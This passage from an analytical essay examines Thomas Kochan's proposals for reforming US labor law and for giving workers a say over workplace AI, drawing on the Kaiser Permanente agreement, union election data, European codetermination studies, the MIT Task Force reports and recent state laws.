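- a national task force of five union and five management members, which Kaiser and the unions must set up within 120 days of ratification to discuss technology planned for two or more of Kaiser's regional markets and make recommendations;
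- employee input into the "lifecycle" of AI, which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions;
- training and an improved project database to help local teams of workers and managers propose uses of technology;
- notice to the union, following local practice, of any new AI that Kaiser will use to monitor productivity or performance.

Kochan and colleagues call the Kaiser agreement the first comprehensive effort by a major health-care employer and its unions to bring worker voice into all phases of decisions about AI. But the national task force can advise on a purchase, not block it, and the words "may include" allow Kaiser to define the problem before bringing workers in. The monitoring clause requires Kaiser to give notice of technology it has already decided to use. In a 2020 interview with MIT News, Kochan had gone further, calling for a legal right to advance notice and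 to discuss technology before employers put it in place.

Kaiser's more than 3,500 local teams may be the more promising part, because they can suggest problems for AI to solve instead of reacting to tools that managers have bought. Their influence will depend on whether executives who control technology spending join the national task force and act on the suggestions, as Kochan and his co-authors recommend. Kochan is not a detached judge of the agreement, because he supplied the framework. However, MIT and outside foundations funded this study, while the Kaiser partnership paid for the one in 2020.

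Other Kaiser workers are more critical of its technology. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), call-center nurses said that AI and surveillance tools put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. Workers have also objected to the use of AI in Kaiser's mental health services. Kaiser replied, in a statement reported by KQED, that it does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. The nurses' complaints show that Kaiser's long partnership has not given all of its workers a say they consider adequate. They do not show that the agreement has failed, because the nurses were approaching their own contract negotiations and The Markup published the complaints before the new task force was due to exist.

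Other unions have bargained directly over job losses. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) lists an agreement that bars Eastern Illinois University from eliminating union-represented positions through layoffs "as a direct result" of generative AI. This promise is firmer than anything in Kaiser's new AI terms, although Kaiser's workers have separate job-security provisions. The university can still leave positions unfilled when people retire, or attribute layoffs to its budget.

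Unions may also lack the technical knowledge to negotiate such protections well. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, studied three union agreements covering 30,000 workers and found that labor leaders had relied on allied unions, federations or academics for technical help. It concluded that leaders would probably need more help to design long-term protection against displacement, because nobody knows how far or how fast AI will develop.

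## Kochan's labor law proposals and what the final report kept

Unions at Kaiser Permanente and in the hotel industry could negotiate over technology because they already had members, contracts and an employer that bargained with them. Most American workers have none of these. In his research brief, Kochan traces part of the problem to four faults in the NLRA: organizing drives rarely end in a contract, employers need not bargain over the choice or design of technology, workers without a majority get no representation, and the law largely rules out works councils at nonunion companies.

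The last three faults follow from the Act and how courts have interpreted it. The claim about organizing drives is empirical, and Kochan takes it from a single study.

### How often organizing drives end in a contract

In *The Eyes of the Needles*, Ferguson (2008) followed 22,382 union organizing drives between 1999 and 2004, starting from the petition for an election. He matched the records of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which runs union elections, with federal mediators' records of first contracts. Out of every 100 petitions, organizers withdrew about 35 before a vote, lost 29 elections and won 36. Of the 36 winning unions, 14 had a contract within a year and 20 within two years. The contract figures are estimates, because the mediators had matching records for only 61% of the wins.

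Kochan's 20% is therefore right for a two-year period. His figure of under 10% covers only one year and applies to drives in which someone had charged the employer with an unfair labor practice, meaning a violation of the Act. Over one year, Ferguson's statistical model gives a success rate of 12.9% without a charge and 9.1% with one, a drop of 30%. Readers who compare Kochan's two figures would think that a charge halves the chance of a contract. Ferguson pairs the same two figures in his discussion, and so do Autor and colleagues in the notes to the task force's final report.

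Employers may not have caused all of that 30% drop, because they may break the law most often where the union is already weak, and unions file some charges for tactical reasons. A simpler version of Ferguson's model showed a drop of 58%. About half of that drop disappeared once he accounted for organizers withdrawing petitions when they expected to lose.

Kochan's conclusion that employers have the dominant say fits some stages better than others. In the elections that unions lost, most voters opposed the union, and earlier charges made no clear difference to who won. The withdrawn petitions are harder to interpret. Organizers usually collect signatures from at least two-thirds of the workers before filing, though they need only 30%, but some must have withdrawn because support had faded.

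The best evidence for Kochan's case concerns what happens after a union wins the vote. Of the 36 unions that won, 16 still had no contract two years later. In the model, a winning union had a 41% chance of a contract within a year if nobody filed a charge during the negotiations, and a 9% chance if somebody did. Kallas and colleagues (2023) later reached a similar result in *Breaking the deadlock*. According to IAM141's *The Battle for a First Contract*, a union's summary of that study, unfair labor practices during bargaining cut the chance of a contract within 18 months by about 71%. Such charges are common. The Economic Policy Institute found that employers faced them in 41.5% of union elections in 2016 and 2017, though a charge is only an accusation.

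### Easier organizing and a wider scope for bargaining

Kochan would simplify union elections and raise the penalties for breaking the rules on elections and first contracts. Under the NLRA, an employer that illegally fires an organizer pays no fine and mainly owes back pay, minus whatever the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. If the worker would have made $40,000 and earned $30,000 in another job, the employer owes about $10,000, which may be much less than a union contract would cost. Penalties during bargaining also matter, because simpler elections alone would not help unions that win and then cannot get a contract.

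He also suggests rights for "minority" unions, which would represent only the workers who join them. If 45 of 100 workers wanted a union, those 45 could have one. The drawback is that several small unions might compete in one workplace, and an employer could play them off against each other. Kochan does not say whether the employer would have to bargain with such a union or only listen to it.

Kochan proposes lifting the limits on what employers must bargain about, so that bargaining covers the design, implementation and use of new technology. If design became a mandatory subject, a hospital planning to buy scheduling software would have to tell the union, share relevant information and negotiate before choosing a product. The union could also strike over the issue. It could not veto the purchase, because the Act requires good-faith bargaining but not agreement, and an employer can generally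 go ahead once talks are deadlocked. German law goes further for systems that monitor employees' behavior or performance. An employer needs the works council's consent to introduce them, and an arbitration panel decides if the two sides cannot agree.

Union history gives employers some grounds to fear that a wider duty to bargain would slow them down. Kochan concedes that adversarial relations too often led to "rigid work rules" and resistance to change. Autor and colleagues write that unions after the Second World War were at times "arguably too strong" and weakened the incentive to improve technology. They cite James Schmitz's 2005 study of American and Canadian iron ore mines, where output per worker roughly doubled in the 1980s after foreign competition forced the mines to change restrictive work practices.

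Kochan replies that he does not want to rebuild the old system and that his changes should encourage collaboration. But the law can only make unions and employers negotiate, and whether they collaborate is up to them. Kaiser and its unions, for example, were already long-standing partners when they designed the Health Hubs. Kochan seems to recognize this, since he also wants the Department of Labor or another agency to fund and promote experiments in cooperation between unions and management. An agency could pay for training and mediation and publicize what worked. This is the mildest of his proposals, and it would do little about employers that do not want a union at all.

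### Bargaining across an industry or region

American unions usually bargain with one employer at a time. An employer that agrees to a raise has higher costs than its competitors, so it has good reason to resist. That disadvantage disappears if every employer in the industry has to give the same raise. Kochan makes a similar argument about training. A company that trains its workers may lose them to a rival that spends nothing on training, so companies train less than would be best for the industry. Employers and unions could share the cost across a region, as they already do in many apprenticeship programs.

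Kochan accepts that employers in mostly nonunion industries will not agree to this voluntarily. He expects the government would have to start the process with a wage board, on which officials, employers and workers' representatives set minimum pay for an industry. New York used one for fast food. A board can raise pay at a company where nobody belongs to a union, which gets around employers' resistance to organizing. But it gives workers less than a union would, because a board that meets occasionally to set a wage cannot help a clerk with an unfair schedule or a badly designed checkout system.

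Common standards also hurt the companies that can least afford them. Autor and colleagues cite evidence that Germany's 2015 national minimum wage moved business from inefficient companies to efficient ones and pushed some smaller firms out of the market. A wage board would probably do the same in its industry. Whether this is good or bad depends on how easily workers at the failing companies find better jobs.

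### Workers the Act does not fit

Domestic workers show why Kochan wants several forms of representation instead of one. Bringing them under the NLRA would achieve little, because a cleaner with eight employers would be the only worker in each household's bargaining unit, and the NLRB does not certify one-person units. Even if she could bargain, she would need eight contracts. Construction is the only industry in which the Act makes special provision for workers who move between employers, as Autor and colleagues note. A board that set minimum terms for every household in a city would suit her better. A 2018 Seattle law created a board to recommend such standards.

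Kochan proposes protecting workers outside the NLRA from retaliation without applying the rest of the law to them. A contractor could not lose work for joining a protest or signing a petition. He does not want to bring all of these workers under the NLRA, because groups such as the Coalition of Immokalee Workers rely on boycotts that it would forbid. His proposal would also cover people whose employer is hard to identify, such as staff at franchised restaurants and drivers for ride-hailing apps.

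Protection from retaliation lets people organize but does not require anyone to bargain with them. Antitrust law may also treat an agreement among independent contractors on what to charge as illegal price-fixing. Kochan observes that none of the newer worker groups has gained as much power as the old unions had or found a reliable income beyond foundation grants. The protection would make these groups' work safer, but they would still need money and a way to pressure companies.

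### Works councils and seats on the board

Kochan would also change the law so that every workforce could have workplace committees, company-wide councils and representatives on the board of directors. These would be open to supervisors and managers as well as ordinary employees, whether or not they had a union. He argues that such bodies let European workers and employers plan for new technology together and ensure that workers share in the gains.

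Unions have long worried that employers would use councils to keep them out. In 1989 Electromation, a nonunion manufacturer in Indiana, set up committees of employees and managers to discuss absences, bonuses and other complaints. The NLRB ruled in 1992 that the company had illegally dominated the committees. Congress then passed the TEAM Act, which would have given employers more freedom to create them. The AFL-CIO opposed the bill, and President Clinton vetoed it in 1996.

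Kochan says little about how to prevent this kind of abuse. He writes that collective bargaining should remain the main channel where it already exists, but the danger is greatest where there is no union yet. Under German law, which offers one answer, employees elect the works council by secret ballot, the employer pays its costs but may not interfere with its work, and members have special protection against dismissal. An American law that only repealed the ban on employer-dominated unions would include none of these safeguards. The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future made a related point in 2019, writing that repeal alone would not solve the problem.

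The evidence from Europe is also weaker than Kochan suggests. He cites *Labor in the Boardroom* (final version 2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining. In 1994 Germany stopped requiring newly formed stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but kept the rule for existing ones. The economists compared companies formed shortly before and shortly after the change. Companies with worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment, which is evidence against the fear that worker directors deter investment. But they did not pay higher wages or share more of their profits with workers.

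Later studies reached similar conclusions. Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Productivity rose slightly, and the effects on pay, job security and health were small at most. In a 2022 review, *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer concluded that board seats and works councils have zero or small positive effects on both workers and companies.

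The review gives three possible reasons: the laws give workers little real authority, the countries that have them already had plenty of informal consultation, and unions and industry-wide agreements may already provide much of what the laws were meant to add. Workers who hold a third of the board seats, for example, can voice their views, but the shareholders' directors can outvote them every time. American workers have less informal consultation and less coverage by unions and industry-wide agreements, so councils might achieve more in the United States. They might also achieve less, because European councils can rely on strong unions for training and advice. The research does show that councils are unlikely to do much damage to companies or to raise pay.

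Kochan also proposed national, state and industry councils for the COVID-19 emergency, on which industry, labor and government would oversee safety, training and the movement of workers into essential jobs. The War Labor Boards had similarly brought the three groups together in wartime. He also suggested making further federal aid to companies conditional on their giving workers a voice, but Congress adopted neither proposal.

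### From the 2019 report to the final report

In its 2019 interim report, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future was certain that the existing system gave workers too little voice, but uncertain what rules should replace it. It also described worker seats on the boards of nonunion companies as illegal. Kochan wrote in his July 2020 brief that the National Labor Relations Act does not address the question, and Autor and colleagues follow him in the final report of November 2020. They also adopt, almost word for word and with a citation, his central conclusion that the country needs several forms of representation for different industries and occupations.

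The two reports treat his six proposals as follows:

| Kochan's proposal | 2019 report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Easier organizing and stronger penalties | No specific proposal | Recommended, with stronger enforcement |
| Bargaining over technology design | No specific proposal | Not recommended; involving workers appears as good management |
| Regional and sectoral bargaining | "Worth considering" | Not recommended |
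| Councils and board seats | Criticizes the legal limits | Recommended in general terms |
| Protection from retaliation outside the NLRA | No specific proposal | Recommended |
| Public support for labor-management cooperation | No specific proposal | Not recommended |

The task force promised in 2019 to elaborate on organizing by region and industry. In their discussion of labor law, Autor and colleagues mention industry-level bargaining only as something workers favored in Kochan's second survey. They call for "new institutions for collective bargaining," which could include industry-level bargaining, but they don't say so or explain why they left it out.

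The final report discusses worker involvement in technology in a section on employers, next to advice on hiring and store management, and gives Kaiser and the hotel union UNITE HERE as examples. Like Kochan, it says that new systems work better when workers are involved early. But Kochan would give unions a legal right to bargain over the design, while the final report leaves the decision to the employer. Its call for new forms of representation in "workplace and corporate decision-making" might eventually cover technology, but it creates no duty to negotiate.

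This reliance on employers is hard to reconcile with what Autor and colleagues write about pay. They doubt that companies will raise wages simply because they start seeing workers as stakeholders, and they want policies that make higher pay attractive or unavoidable. The same doubt applies to technology, because a company that expects to save money by eliminating jobs has little reason to invite the people in those jobs to help choose the software.

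### What has become law

The bill closest to Kochan's proposals on organizing is the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, or PRO Act. It would fine employers for violations, send disputes over first contracts to mediation and then arbitration, and treat many independent contractors as employees. The House of Representatives passed it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on it. Supporters reintroduced it in 2025, when Republicans controlled both houses, and it stalled. Even the PRO Act would not make technology design a mandatory subject of bargaining or legalize works councils at nonunion companies. A 2022 Republican bill also failed. It would have allowed employer-sponsored committees and let large companies have a nonvoting worker on their boards.

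Kochan had warned that labor law would be hard to change, noting that major attempts under Presidents Carter, Clinton and Obama had all failed. Federal policy has since moved further from what he wanted. According to Jacobin's *US Union Membership Actually Held Steady in 2025* (2026), a March 2025 executive order directed agencies to ignore the contracts and bargaining rights of nearly a million federal workers. The NLRA does not cover those workers, so the order did not change the Act. The same month, President Trump ordered deep cuts to the federal mediation service, which helps unions and employers settle disputes, although a court later blocked them. The cuts were nearly the opposite of Kochan's plan for public support of cooperation.

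States have done more, but they generally cannot regulate what the NLRA already covers. In late 2025, federal judges blocked laws in New York and California that would have let state agencies take over some private-sector union cases from the NLRB. States can still set minimum standards and legislate for workers the Act excludes.

Sectoral standards have made the most progress. In 2023 California created a council for fast-food chains and raised their workers' minimum wage to $20 an hour from April 2024, and Minnesota set up a board for nursing homes. In 2024 Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers the right to form unions and bargain with the companies statewide, and California passed a similar law in 2025. A union in Massachusetts can bargain for all drivers once a quarter of active drivers support it. State officials must approve the terms, which helps protect the drivers from antitrust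 claims. These laws combine two of Kochan's ideas, sectoral bargaining and protection for people outside the NLRA, but they cover only a few occupations.

Even a modest requirement on workplace technology has proved difficult to enact. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in decisions about their jobs, but not to bargain with them over those systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

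Union membership has barely changed since 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Union Members — 2025* (2026), counted 14.7 million members in 2025, or 10.0% of wage and salary workers, compared with 10.3% in 2019. In the private sector, where the NLRA applies, the rate was 5.9%, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026), down from 6.2% in 2019. The Bureau cautions that the 2025 figures are not strictly comparable with those for other years because a government shutdown prevented it from collecting data that October.
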